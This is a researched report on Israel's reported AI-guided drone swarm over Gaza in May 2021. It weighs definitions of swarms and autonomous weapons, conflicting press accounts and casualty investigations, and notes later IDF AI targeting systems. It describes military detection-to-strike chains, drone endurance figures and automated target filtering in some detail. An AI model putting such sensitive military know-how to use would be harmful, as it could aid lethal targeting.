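# Israel's reported use of an AI-guided drone swarm in Gaza in May 2021

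## The May 2021 fighting and what counts as a drone swarm

In the summer of 2021, defence and general media reported that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had flown a swarm of small drones, guided by artificial intelligence, over the Gaza Strip during the fighting in May. Many called it the first use of a drone swarm in combat, and some described drones that found and attacked people with no human involved. Whether those descriptions are accurate depends on how "swarm" and "autonomous weapon" are defined, and on facts that the IDF at first kept secret and then released only in part.

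### Operation Guardian of the Walls

Israel calls the campaign Operation Guardian of the Walls. According to the IDF's *Operation Guardian of the Walls* (2021), it began at 6:03 p.m. on 10 May 2021, when armed groups in Gaza fired rockets towards Jerusalem. These groups were Hamas, which controlled Gaza, and the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The campaign ended with a ceasefire at 2 a.m. on 21 May, according to *Escalation from the Gaza Strip*, a summary by the Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center, an Israeli research centre.

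*Implementation of Human Rights Council resolutions S-9/1 and S-12/1* (2022), by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), gives the most careful count of the fire and of the dead. Palestinian groups fired 3,240 rockets and 1,158 mortar rounds towards Israel, 4,398 in all, so the IDF's figure of "almost 4,400 rockets" evidently includes the mortar rounds. About 680 of the projectiles fell inside Gaza. The IDF fired 1,768 missiles and 2,455 shells into Gaza.

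In Gaza, 261 Palestinians died, at least 130 of them civilians and 67 children. OHCHR attributes at least 241 of these deaths to Israeli attacks. Palestinian rockets that fell short may have killed at least 18 more people, and two deaths could not be attributed to either side.

Counts of the deaths in Israel range from 10 to 14. OHCHR gives 10 Israeli citizens and residents, leaving out indirect deaths. *Protection of Civilians Report* (2021), from the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, gives 13 people, and a note in OCHA's *Gaza Strip* (2021) says its toll includes three foreign nationals and one soldier. The three foreign nationals would account for the difference between the two UN counts. The Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center counts 14, including two people who died while running for shelter.

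Israel's Iron Dome air defence system intercepted roughly 1,600 of the 1,750 projectiles that were on course for built-up areas, according to JINSA's *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021). The often-quoted 90 per cent interception rate comes from these figures, so it is not a share of everything fired. Retired US officers wrote the assessment for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, and it is sympathetic to Israel. The officers judged that the IDF had complied with the law of armed conflict, whereas OHCHR had serious concerns about Israel's compliance.

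Stopping the rockets at their source was much harder. The Times of Israel's July article *In apparent world first, IDF deployed drone swarms in Gaza fighting* (2021) reports that Hamas and Islamic Jihad had buried launchpads in schoolyards and home gardens. An Israeli drone photograph in the article shows 14 underground launchpads in one schoolyard. Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, deplored the placement of military assets in densely populated areas. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. human rights chief says Israeli airstrikes on Gaza may be war* (2021) reports her warning that Israeli airstrikes on such areas might be war crimes if they proved indiscriminate and disproportionate.

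The IDF reported some 600 attacks on rocket and mortar launchers, but the firing continued almost until the end of the fighting. The daily number of rockets dropped somewhat after the first days and then held steady. The retired officers at JINSA thought the drop more likely came from Hamas saving its rockets than from Israeli strikes. They were unsure why Israel had not done better. Its leaders may have had other priorities or thought the risk to civilians around the launchers too high, or air power may have been unable to do more without ground troops.

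Israel sent no ground force into Gaza. Israel National News reported that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said after the ceasefire that he would have ordered one if necessary, but had thought he could achieve the goal by other means. Because Iron Dome intercepted most of the dangerous fire, he was also under less pressure to send soldiers in than he and his predecessors had been in earlier rounds of fighting. The IDF therefore had to look for hidden launchers from outside, and buried launchers are hard to see until they fire. The Times of Israel reported that small quadcopters each watched a patch of southern Gaza, and when they detected a launch, other armed aircraft or ground units attacked the spot.

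The IDF was also using AI to find targets at the time, which is easy to confuse with a drone swarm but does not involve drones coordinating with one another in the air. Israeli Military Intelligence called the campaign the world's "first AI war", largely because of this target-finding software, which helps analysts pick targets out of intelligence data. According to JINSA's officers, the software learned the patterns typical of command posts or rocket launchers, searched years of collected intelligence for similar patterns, and passed candidates to human analysts for review. The IDF had not kept records of the candidates that analysts rejected, so the software had no data from which to learn what a target is *not*.

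### What makes a group of drones a swarm

A drone swarm is several drones that exchange information and coordinate their actions. Many drones flown at once, each by its own pilot or along its own pre-set path, are not a swarm in this sense. Exchanging information lets the group do things that its members could not do separately. For example, if one drone crashes, another can take over its task without waiting for a pilot to notice.

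This usage is common but not official. *Robotic Swarms* (2020), published by the UN's disarmament institute, UNIDIR, acknowledged that no agreed definition existed. Its working definition requires robots to coordinate their actions to pursue a goal collectively, but it sets no minimum size, so two units could be enough. The description that Fox News quoted in its July 2021 story on Gaza refers to "hundreds of drones" and "emergent behavior", meaning group behaviour that arises as each unit reacts to the others. A handful of quadcopters could meet UNIDIR's definition but would be too few to fit this description.

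Researchers and policy specialists also disagree about what kind of coordination makes a group of drones a swarm. In *The Question of Swarms Control* (2019), Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher on military technology at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes four arrangements. In the simplest, one leader commands every unit directly. In the second, a hierarchy passes tasks down through several layers. The other two have no leader. In one, the units settle who does what by a vote or an auction, and in the other, each unit responds to those around it, as birds in a flock do. Many roboticists would not call the two arrangements with a central planner swarms, but Verbruggen included them because people who discuss military policy usually do.

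Verbruggen (2021) was stricter about what a swarm must be able to do. In *Drone swarms*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, she required units to interact with one another, share goals, and carry them out together while responding to their surroundings. She concluded that, by this standard, "swarms do not exist yet on the battlefield". The article appeared on 3 February 2021, three months before the fighting in Gaza.

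Most of what the media called swarms failed her test because the drones did not communicate. An Indian military demonstration failed it, and the 2019 drone attacks by Yemeni rebels probably did too, since she thought one application had sent commands to many drones at once. Even serious development programmes were at an early stage. In December 2020, researchers on a US project called Golden Horde tested swarming software on just two weapons, using a pre-written playbook of behaviours for different conditions, and the weapons bombed the wrong target. She called what had been displayed so far "proto-swarms" at most. She acknowledged that it can be hard to tell a real swarm from many drones flying at the same time.

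Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone expert, defined the term more broadly. He told The Times of Israel that a swarm is a number of aircraft flying together for a specific mission, whether military or "making a bunch of pretty lights in the sky". The article adds that the aircraft must communicate and coordinate to at least some extent. Inbar would not call the attack by drones and cruise missiles on the Saudi oil company Aramco a swarm; he described it as a coordinated attack by several drones.

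The two experts disagreed about whether light shows count as drone swarms. Verbruggen excluded the show at the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang because the operators had programmed every drone to fly a set pattern and the drones did not interact. Inbar included a show that same year over Mount Herzl in Jerusalem, where hundreds of drones flew in formation for Israel's Independence Day. He said that keeping so many aircraft in place through wind and changing air was difficult, and that only large companies such as Intel, which ran the show, could do it.

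These were two different shows, so both experts may have been right. Perhaps the drones over Jerusalem exchanged information and those over Pyeongchang did not. But Inbar's stated reason is the difficulty of the flying, which is a poor test because a well-programmed display can be very hard to stage even if no drone responds to the others. If the Jerusalem drones were only following pre-set paths, they should fail the article's own condition as well as Verbruggen's.

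Inbar said drones can swarm to different degrees. With five drones, an operator can steer one while the others copy it, which he called a lower level of capability. With 50, one of the "smarter" drones might send five aircraft to one street and five to another, and the operators would not necessarily know about this or control it in real time. Some swarms have commander drones like this, with more computing power than the rest, while in others all the aircraft work as equals. Humans still set the mission in every case, though the article adds "currently, anyway".

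We learn little from the report that Israel used a swarm in Gaza. As Inbar uses the term, a swarm could be five quadcopters copying a sixth. To call it a swarm by Verbruggen's standard, we would need to know that the drones adjusted to one another and to what was happening below them.

### Coordination and the decision to use force

Even a full account of the drones' coordination would not establish who decided to attack. Official definitions of an autonomous weapon concern that decision. In a March 2026 position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which regards itself as the guardian of the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that, "once activated, can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention" (ICRC, 2026).

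The ICRC's earlier *International Committee of the Red Cross position on autonomous weapon systems* (2021) explains how autonomous weapons work. A person switches on or launches the weapon. Its sensors then take in the surroundings, and a match with a generalised "target profile" triggers the strike. The person therefore does not choose the specific target, and may not know when or where the strike will come. By coincidence, the ICRC dated this position 12 May 2021, two days into the fighting in Gaza.

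The US military's definition, in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, is close to this one. The January 2023 version, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, provided they can otherwise pick and attack targets unaided. States have debated such weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) without agreeing on a definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* observes that the US definition rests mainly on the human operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. Neither the Red Cross's definition nor the Pentagon's depends on the number of units or on communication between them.

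A system can therefore have either coordination or autonomy in attack without the other, and there are examples of all four combinations. Turkey attacked a Syrian military convoy with what the media called a swarm, but Verbruggen pointed out that the drones were separate and remotely controlled, so they did not coordinate and humans made the decisions. The Phalanx gun system, which defends ships, is not a swarm, but it can fire automatically at incoming threats. Defense One (2021) describes it as one of the rare autonomous weapons already in service.

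In Ukraine, soldiers have flown small groups of armed drones that coordinate with each other. A human operator sets the target and software determines which drone attacks first and when, so the group is a swarm but not an autonomous weapon.

The evidence is weaker for the remaining combination, a swarm that also selects its own targets. Ukrainian forces reportedly tested ten such drones near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI, and killed Russian soldiers with no human input into the final decision. The account became public only in June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), it comes from one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it.

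If The Times of Israel described the Gaza drones correctly, they belong with the swarms that don't use force themselves, since separate armed units carried out the attacks. However, a machine-written entry in a public database of AI incidents, OECD's *Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time* (2021), treats coordination in flight as a decision to kill. It says that "fully autonomous" drones identified and attacked targets without human intervention after launch.

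Even a swarm that only watches can be dangerous, because the information it gathers can lead to a deadly strike, as Verbruggen warned in 2019. A human who formally approves that strike may do so without critically assessing the machine's recommendation.

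## What the unit's commander and the defence press described

Two accounts are closest to the event. Tamir Eshel, a defence journalist, published the first in the trade magazine Defense Update in June 2021, a few weeks after the ceasefire. The second comes from the commander of the company that flew the drones. The press gave only his rank and a Hebrew initial, Major "Mem", for security reasons. He spoke to the Hebrew-language site Walla News, and The Times of Israel relayed his words in English on 10 July 2021.

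Both accounts warrant some caution. Mem was describing his own unit's success, while Eshel named no informants and called the company's results "stunning". Mem's statements also reached English readers in translation, which matters because the main dispute depends on a few of his words.

### The company and its purpose

According to Eshel, the Paratroopers Brigade converted one of its combat support companies, which had operated mortars, into a Seek-and-Destroy company. Elbit Systems, Israel's biggest arms manufacturer, supplied the drones, weapons and network under the direction of the defence ministry and the IDF's ground forces. The Israel Security Agency, the domestic intelligence service, helped give the company's operators access to national intelligence databases. Mem told Walla that his soldiers had prepared and trained for a year. They kept refining the system with Elbit while using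 it in the fighting.

To save time, the IDF wanted company commanders to be able to order and approve attacks themselves, using their own weapons or calling on artillery, ships or aircraft. Eshel said a drone may spot a rocket crew at once, but the request to fire can take hours to pass up through the levels of command, and by then the crew has gone.

### From detection to strike

Together, the two accounts describe most of the sequence. It began when one of the quadcopters detected a launch in the area it was monitoring. A launcher was still worth attacking after it had fired because, according to The Times of Israel, some of the buried launchpads were built for repeated use.

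The drones' observations then went into Torch 750, the latest version of the IDF's digital command network. Earlier versions had served higher headquarters, but Eshel wrote that this one extended to companies and platoons, whose soldiers used it through apps on tablets. Torch 750 compared these observations with stored intelligence, including intercepted communications and material from cyber operations. It also searched for anomalies that might indicate a hidden enemy. This gave the company a second way to find targets, since an anomaly could appear before anyone had fired.

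The company command post then assessed the possible targets and chose which to attack. Torch 750 could assign the attack to any suitable unit under the brigade's command, or pass it to aircraft through a direct link at battalion level. Afterwards the drones checked the site again for damage. Eshel said the whole sequence took "minutes".

Eshel listed Iron Sting, an Elbit mortar bomb guided by GPS and laser, among the weapons that Seek-and-Destroy companies can use, but he did not report that anyone fired it in May. The bomb had passed its acceptance tests only in March 2021.

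In this description, software does the flagging and matching, and people at a command post choose the targets. Eshel did not explain how they assessed a target, how many they rejected, or how much time they had for each. But there would be little reason to give company commanders the authority to approve attacks if the software approved them. Nothing Mem said suggests that it did, and the claims of strikes with no human input came from other sources.

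Both accounts give much less detail on how the drones coordinated. Eshel wrote that they shared a network and used artificial intelligence to work as a group, and The Times of Israel also reported that they communicated. Neither gave an example of one drone changing its behaviour because of another. Giving each quadcopter its own patch does not require the drones to react to one another, since an operator could divide up the ground before take-off. The drones may well have coordinated closely, but the published details do not show it.

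Mem reported "more than 30 sorties with the drone swarms", and Eshel likewise wrote of over 30 missions, or about three a day over the 11-day campaign. Eshel added that the company destroyed dozens of targets several kilometres inside Gaza. Neither account broke that figure down or said how many of the targets were launchers.

The company's contribution to the campaign was modest. If "dozens" meant 60 targets, and every one was a launcher, the company would account for about a tenth of the IDF's roughly 600 attacks on launchers. But StrategyPage (2021), a military news site, said the conflict ended in ten days because the swarms made it possible to detect launch and storage sites quickly. That claim is hard to reconcile with rocket fire that held steady until almost the end.

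### The probable drone

Elbit made the drones, but neither Mem nor Eshel named the model that flew in May. It was most likely Elbit's Thor, a quadcopter that Eshel described at length as one of the company's drones for the IDF. StrategyPage also said it was "probably" the Thor, but noted that Israel had not revealed the model. Photographs don't settle the question because those in The Times of Israel are undated, and Eshel noted that the IDF had used commercial drones as stand-ins while it developed the swarm.

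According to Eshel, the Thor could stay airborne for 75 minutes, operate up to 10 km away and fly about 600 metres above the ground. It carried up to 3 kg, including a day-and-night camera, and was very quiet. He gave its maximum speed as 40 km/h, but StrategyPage gave 40 km/h as the economical cruising speed and 65 km/h as the maximum.

By these figures, one drone could watch a launch site for roughly 45 minutes if the site were 10 km away and the drone flew at 40 km/h. The trip would take 15 minutes each way, or 30 of the drone's 75 minutes of flight time.

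In practice the time would be shorter, because a careful operator keeps some battery in reserve and wind can slow the return. If Eshel is right that 40 km/h is the maximum, flying at 30 km/h would leave only 35 minutes. StrategyPage's 65 km/h would leave about 56 minutes in theory, but fast flight drains the battery, which would cancel some or all of the gain. Distance makes a larger difference. At 4 km, which better fits Eshel's "several kilometers beyond the border", a drone flying at 40 km/h could watch for 63 minutes.

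To watch the more distant site continuously, the company would need to send a fresh drone every 45 minutes. Two drones could take turns if the crew landed one, changed its battery and relaunched it within 15 minutes. Watching five such sites at once would therefore require about ten drones.

No one gave the actual number of drones. The Times of Israel wrote of "small flocks". StrategyPage wrote of "a few dozen quadcopters" flying in shifts but gave no source for the figure, and elsewhere in the same article it described a swarm as "dozens or more". Mem cited 30 sorties but did not say how many aircraft took part in each.

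### Where the accounts conflict

The most important disagreement is over whether the swarm itself attacked anything. Eshel wrote that the company's drones worked in groups to gather intelligence, find targets and "deliver precision attacks". He also wrote that the swarms carried out the entire sequence, from locating the enemy to checking the damage. This cannot be literally true, since he says in the same sentence that targets were assessed at the company command post. He seems to have credited the drones with everything the company did.

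Mem's statements leave it unclear whether the swarm itself attacked targets. He said that "the aerial detection system is able to find the enemy and destroy it", which sounds like a swarm that attacks. But when he described the sorties, he said that the swarms collected intelligence and "assisted other drones to carry out attacks on the targets". The Times of Israel was also inconsistent, first reporting that the flocks both spotted launches and attacked the sites, then later in the same article attributing the attacks to other forces.

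The more specific statements should count for more. When Mem and The Times of Israel explained who did what, both said the swarm found the target and something else hit it. The newspaper had also learned of this arrangement during the fighting, before Mem's interview.

It is unclear what the "other drones" were. They could have been large armed aircraft flown by the air force, or small attack drones that belonged to Mem's company. Eshel mentioned that some purpose-built drones delivered "kinetic effects", military language for physical attack, and that different types could operate together on one network. If small armed drones flew in May, whether "the swarm" attacked depends on whether they count as part of it. In either case, it would not follow that software chose the targets.

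Eshel wrote that the company first used its swarms on 6 May, "as the fighting in the south erupted", but the campaign opened on 10 May. This is probably not a mistyped date, because he also called it a 15-day conflict, and 6 May is 15 days before the ceasefire of 21 May. He may have counted from the unrest in Jerusalem that came before the rockets, but he also wrote that the conflict erupted after the rocket attack on Jerusalem, which happened on 10 May. The Times of Israel placed the swarm's flights within the 11-day campaign. Without a second source for the earlier date, 10 May or soon after is the safer reading.

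Some reports disagree about which unit flew the drones. United With Israel, a pro-Israel news site, cited Walla in reporting that it was the IDF's experimental Ghost Unit. The Times of Israel cited the same Walla report but said a company of the Paratroopers Brigade flew them, using concepts the Ghost Unit had developed. *Israel Uses AI-Controlled Drone Swarms in Combat*, from the Turkish defence news site TurDef, describes Mem as the commander of a company of the Ghost Unit but also quotes a description of his unit as a company of the Paratroopers Brigade.

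Eshel's article helps explain the confusion. He wrote that a "Multi-Dimensional Group" tested new equipment and that the paratroopers developed their Seek-and-Destroy company in parallel. This group is evidently the Ghost Unit, since Ynetnews gives "Refaim", Hebrew for "ghosts", as another name for the Multidimensional Unit. Soldiers from the Paratroopers Brigade also joined that unit when the IDF formed it, according to *IDF forms first 'multi-dimensional' unit*, published by the British defence publisher Janes. A reporter could easily confuse the company with the Ghost Unit. But the two fullest accounts both name the paratroopers, and they are probably right.

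### Later orders and the 2026 documents

The IDF planned to expand the programme. Mem described Gaza as something of a trial run for a war against Hezbollah, the much stronger armed group in Lebanon. The ground forces' command recommended converting every combat support company in the regular army within a year, according to Eshel.

In March 2022 Elbit announced that it would supply the British Army with five swarms of six drones each, Jennings reported for Janes in *Elbit to provide 'swarming drone‘ capability for British Army*. The drones were for surveillance and would constantly relay information to one another and to a ground station, which would highlight changes in the landscape. Elbit said that they could keep watch for up to eight hours. A Thor with 75 minutes' endurance could not do that alone, so the British swarms must use either a different aircraft or drones flying in relays.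 The order shows that Elbit was willing to call six drones a swarm, but it is not evidence that the swarms over Gaza had six.

A purchase in December 2024 is more closely connected to the paratroopers' company. In *Israel MOD Purchases Advanced Drones and Autonomous Systems from Elbit Systems* (2024), the Israel Ministry of Defense announced contracts worth about $40 million. They covered intelligence-gathering drones "capable of operating within Seek & Strike swarms", a name very close to "Seek-and-Destroy". The ministry listed drones with attack capabilities separately, along with small strike drones for use in cities. So by 2024 a drone in a "strike" swarm could be there only to gather intelligence, which would fit Mem's description of his sorties.

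The ministry did not name the models. Lappin (2024), in *Israel orders Elbit UAVs for ground forces*, thought the order probably included drones using Legion-X, Elbit's software for autonomous missions, and identified the Thor as the main drone for that software. By then Elbit had an armed version, the TerminaThor, which can drop six bomblets of 1.2 kg each. This does not show that the Thor was armed this way in 2021, because Elbit announced the TerminaThor only in 2024, and six bomblets weigh 7.2 kg, more than twice what the Thor in Eshel's article could carry.

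Development has continued since then. On 9 September 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *"Армия роботов" становится реальностью* (2026) reported that FUSE, a company within Elbit, had presented systems that let one operator control a swarm of drones and robots. In the Jewish Chronicle the same day, Swan's *Robotics wars* (2026) reported that the IDF would set up an "AI and autonomous warfare branch" to oversee robots in the air, on land and at sea.

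On 5 June 2026, Omer Benjakob reported in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz on internal IDF documents that give more detail about AI in Israeli drones, though in much larger aircraft. The documents concern the use of the Hermes 450 and Hermes 900, Elbit aircraft that can carry missiles, after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. A system called Server in the Sky runs on a computer aboard the drone. According to Haaretz, as quoted by Glenton (2026) in *Israel’s AI drones hoover up info to prioritise which Palestinians to kill*, it detects and classifies targets, then decides whether to track them or pass them to a command centre, pilots or ground troops.

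Server in the Sky also manages the fleet. If cloud blocks one drone's view, or a drone has to dodge a missile, another automatically takes over its task. The 2021 accounts claimed this kind of coordination but gave no examples of it. A second system uses ten cameras to let a single drone film 80 square kilometres at once, more than a fifth of the Gaza Strip. Operators can play the recording backwards to trace where someone came from.

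The documents reportedly refer to "AI-based recommendations and decisions". In the quoted passages, these decisions are about what to track and whom to inform, and Haaretz wrote that a human was "clearly in the loop". Haaretz was less sure about automatic filters called "gatekeepers", which in such systems can determine whether a human operator receives an alert. An activist's post, *Elbit Systems’ drones, using AI and mass surveillance, are at the forefront*, takes the reference to AI-based decisions to mean that some of Elbit's weapons may have no human oversight at all, which goes further than the quoted passages do.

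According to Kikar HaShabbat's *בינה מלאכותית במל"טים* (2026), a Hebrew summary of the Haaretz report, the IDF replied that it uses AI only as an aid and not as a replacement for human judgement. Its directives require a person to assess each strike individually, considering the nature of the target, the military advantage relative to the expected collateral damage, and possible precautions. Elbit and the defence ministry declined to comment.

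The reply sets out what the rules require, which may differ from what officers do under pressure. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported on Lavender, software that marked suspected militants as possible bombing targets. According to the magazine, early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence. Lavender does not fly drones, but the question of whether practice matched the rules also applies to the command post in Eshel's account, where soldiers had minutes to assess what the swarm had found.

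## How news reports retold the story and what was verified

Most of the stories that made the swarm famous relied on New Scientist, a British science magazine, rather than on Eshel or Mem. Around the beginning of July 2021, the magazine reported that Israel had used an AI-guided drone swarm in combat. *IDF Debuts Drone Swarms to Seek and Attack Hidden Targets* (Eshel, 2021) had described the swarm on 13 June, but the Daily Alert, a digest of news about Israel, summarised it only on 5 July, when the New Scientist story was already spreading. The Times of Israel relayed Mem's account in English on 10 July. The journalists who wrote the first wave of English-language stories had therefore probably not seen the clearest statement that other forces carried out the attacks.

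### One magazine report, several versions

This account of the New Scientist report relies on outlets that cited it, and they disagree on the most important point, whether a human directed the drones. *Israel deploys the world’s first AI-guided drone swarm in real combat*, from the technology news site ForkLog, describes a human "issuing commands and directing the squadron's actions". ForkLog explained that each drone normally needs its own operator, but in Gaza specialists had joined several drones into one network controlled by AI. The Sun, a British tabloid, cited the same magazine but said the drones had no human input. War News Updates' blog post *In A World First Israel Used AI-Guided Swarm Of Combat Drones* (2021) reproduces the tabloid's headline, which said Israel used the swarm to "hunt down and blitz Hamas terrorists with NO human input".

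ForkLog's version is more believable because it fits Eshel's description of a command post that chose which targets to attack. It also suggests how the mistake arose, since most of the drones have no pilot of their own if one person directs the whole group. The Sun's opening lines come close to this, saying that the drones had no human input "but instead link together using artificial intelligence". On its own, that could be a clumsy description of how the drones flew, but the headline turned it into a claim about killing.

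Eshel had already claimed in June, before The Sun did, that the swarm itself attacked. ForkLog also reported the Israeli military as saying that the drones' main purpose was to detect, identify and attack militants. De Lea (2021), in *Israel used swarm of drones to attack Hamas terrorists*, a Fox News story, likewise cited New Scientist as reporting that the IDF had used AI to "identify and strike targets". That wording leaves room for a human decision, but it omits the other aircraft and ground units that carried out the strikes, according to The Times of Israel.

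New Scientist's report evidently included a caution from Arthur Holland of UNIDIR, who told the magazine that the systems "probably fall quite far short" of the large, intelligent swarms that might one day disrupt warfare. He said that, if confirmed, they were a small step in a gradual growth of autonomy. Dunhill (2021) quoted him in *First "AI War"*, on the popular-science site IFLScience. De Lea instead quoted a US Air Force report on swarms that attack hundreds of points at once.

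The Jerusalem Post later repeated part of the Air Force passage but attributed it only to "another report", immediately after mentioning New Scientist, so a reader could easily have taken it for a description of what happened in Gaza. The newspaper was otherwise more careful than most. It acknowledged that much about the technology was still secret and said the evidence pointed to drones working together, not to "killer robots". It cited Eshel, IFLScience and New Scientist, but IFLScience had drawn on New Scientist, so these were not three independent confirmations.

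A UN report from the same period may have made the "no human input" version easier to believe. It described a drone in Libya that may have attacked people without an operator's order. Dunhill and ForkLog both mentioned the Libya case alongside the Gaza swarm, though it was a separate event involving a different drone.

Some outlets then copied the most dramatic version, which added no evidence. Analytics Drift's *Israel used Artificial Intelligence Drones For Hunting Down And Blitz Hamas Terrorists* kept The Sun's verb "blitz" even though it no longer fitted the grammar. The claim that the swarm itself attacked also persisted. Straight Arrow News' much later *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* says that Israel "reported a swarm strike in Gaza in 2021". Mem, who gave more detail, had said that the swarm helped other drones to attack.

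### The "first AI war"

The IDF's phrase "first AI war" was in the news before any of these stories about the swarm. World War Defence's *Israel's operation against Hamas was the world's first AI war* (2021) reposted the opening of a Jerusalem Post article from May. The opening quotes a senior Intelligence Corps officer calling AI "a key component and power multiplier in fighting the enemy" and refers to machine learning and supercomputing, but does not mention drones.

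By July, some writers had merged the two subjects. Dunhill wrote that the drone swarm and supercomputers searched the IDF's data for new targets. The EurAsian Times' *Not Only Iron Dome, But Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ensured Israel’s Stupendous Success* discussed AI-controlled swarms directly under a heading about the "Artificial Intelligence War", then described how the IDF collected information for its AI.

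Target-finding AI sorts stored intelligence for human analysts, whereas the swarm's software coordinated drones in flight. *Beyond The Headlines*, an article on the IDF's use of military AI, similarly treats targeting support as "nonweaponized" AI, separate from autonomous weapons.

The confusion is understandable because both kinds of software helped look for rocket launchers. Analysts used AI to search satellite and aerial images for buried launchpads, while the quadcopters watched for launches as they happened. The Times of Israel introduced the swarm as "one use of artificial intelligence" just after explaining the phrase "first AI war". The company's command network also combined the drones' observations with stored intelligence. But "first AI war" does not indicate how independently the drones acted, and a reader who thinks it refers to them will greatly overestimate their part in the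 campaign.

Even the target-finding software may have done less than the phrase suggests. In *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Noah Sylvia discusses Habsora, or "the Gospel", a system that reportedly generates targets and estimates civilian casualties. He doubts that any army would trust AI with so much, and thinks it more likely that software found patterns in the data and people turned them into targets.

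In September 2025 a former senior IDF officer told The Jerusalem Post that the IDF's AI models had produced 400 new targets on some days, compared with 50 to 100 in the whole of 2009, and that high-ranking officers independently checked each one. He also called the war then under way the first AI war. The newspaper pointed out that the IDF had already given that title to the 2021 campaign, so the phrase is better understood as a slogan than as a claim about what any particular system did.

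### The OECD entry and the main claims

The incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, went further than the newspapers. Its machine-written entry describes the swarm as "fully autonomous" and also attributes "numerous militant deaths" to the drones. The monitor separates incidents, in which AI has caused harm, from hazards, in which it could cause harm. The software classed the event as an incident because the drones were "explicitly described as autonomous" and because their use had led to deaths. That reasoning relies on a description of the drones as proof of what they did. A notice on the page says its contents do not represent the OECD's official views, so it would be wrong to cite the entry as an OECD finding.

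The first-hand accounts do not support the entry's claim about deaths. Eshel counted missions and destroyed targets, and Mem spoke of attacks on targets, but neither reported any deaths. With dozens of targets destroyed, people may well have died in strikes that the swarm assisted. The IDF estimated that its strikes killed about 100 militants during the whole campaign, but it did not say how many died in attacks involving this company.

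The claim that the drones coordinated has better support, though it is still limited. ForkLog reported that AI allowed the drones to continue if the enemy destroyed part of the swarm. This is the most specific account of coordination in the 2021 coverage, but it describes only what the system could do. Neither Eshel nor Mem mentioned losing a drone, so there is no reported case of the others taking over.

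| Claim | Main sources | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A swarm flew | Mem, in The Times of Israel; Eshel | Strong. The unit's commander said so on the record, and Israel allowed publication. |
| It coordinated itself | Eshel; The Times of Israel; ForkLog | Moderate. They agree that the drones were networked, but none describes an instance of one drone reacting to another. |
| It found targets | Mem; Eshel; The Times of Israel | Fairly strong. The accounts agree, but there is no outside confirmation. |
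| It struck them | Eshel; De Lea | Weak. The more specific statements credit other drones, aircraft or ground units. |
| It chose whom to kill | The Sun; OECD | None from first-hand accounts. Eshel wrote that the company command post assessed and selected the targets. |
| It killed people | OECD | None for deaths caused directly by the swarm. Deaths in strikes it assisted are plausible but undocumented. |

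Even the well-supported claims depend on the word of the IDF or Eshel's unnamed informants. This matters little for the first claim, because the IDF had no obvious reason to invent a swarm. It had more reason to exaggerate how well the swarm worked, as did Elbit, which sells the technology.

### What outside investigators could check

Independent investigators could look in time-stamped drone video for one quadcopter moving to cover ground that another had left, and check flight logs to see whether a person had ordered the move. They might be able to tell from wreckage which model was used and whether it carried a weapon. To connect the swarm to a death, they would have to trace a particular strike back through the command network to something the drones had detected.

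The main investigations of the May 2021 strikes did not produce evidence of this kind. Human Rights Watch (2021) examined three attacks that killed 62 civilians and a fourth that killed two. Its researchers interviewed 30 Palestinians in person, visited the sites and studied satellite images, video and munition fragments. They concluded that Israel had dropped 1,000-kilogram guided bombs on al-Wahda Street in Gaza City, where 44 people died. They attributed the destruction of a house in al-Shati refugee camp to a smaller guided bomb and eight deaths near Beit Hanoun to a guided missile, and did not mention a drone swarm.

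A quadcopter that can lift 3 kg could not have dropped those bombs. But the fragments don't rule out that the swarm helped find the targets, since they only identify the weapon used. There is also little reason to expect that the paratroopers' company was involved in these four attacks. All four were in the north of the Gaza Strip, whereas The Times of Israel placed the quadcopters over the south. Mem's company was looking for rocket launchers, while Human Rights Watch had focused on attacks that killed many civilians and where it could find no military target.

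*Why did they bomb us?* (2021), by Airwars, a British organisation that monitors civilian casualties, covered far more strikes. It used 3,903 local sources to document 128 reported incidents of civilian harm in Gaza, and estimated that Israeli strikes killed 151 to 192 civilians. Only about 8 per cent of the roughly 1,500 strikes that Israel declared were linked to reports of civilian harm. The study was not designed to examine the rest, which would probably include a strike on a launcher in an empty yard.

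Local reports can reveal little about the aircraft involved, as one entry in the organisation's archive shows. For a strike on Nuseirat refugee camp on 18 May, Airwars (2021) lists the type as airstrike, artillery and drone strike, and one local outlet blamed an artillery shell. Even "drone strike" could refer to a large missile-carrying aircraft. Witnesses would have been even less likely to notice a quiet quadcopter hundreds of metres up, especially at night, when StrategyPage wrote that Israel sent the swarms over urban areas.

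The IDF is best placed to answer these questions, but it has kept its findings secret. In November 2021 it told Airwars that it had conducted many reviews of the operation but could not publish them because they were classified. In July, Israel had also refused to let senior Human Rights Watch researchers enter Gaza.

A later study of different drones in Gaza had more physical evidence. *Lethal Precision Without Accountability* (Syed, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) investigated armed quadcopters for the Costs of War project at Brown University. Mimi Syed, an emergency doctor, had documented 18 children with single gunshot wounds while working in Gaza in August and September 2024. The people who brought them to hospital blamed quadcopters in 90 per cent of the cases.

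The team analysed five cases in detail and identified the bullets as 5.56 mm rounds, which Israeli forces commonly use, rather than the 7.62 mm rounds used in Hamas's rifles. In three cases the bullets appeared to have entered at angles of 30 to 60 degrees, steeper than the team would expect from someone shooting from ground level or a raised position.

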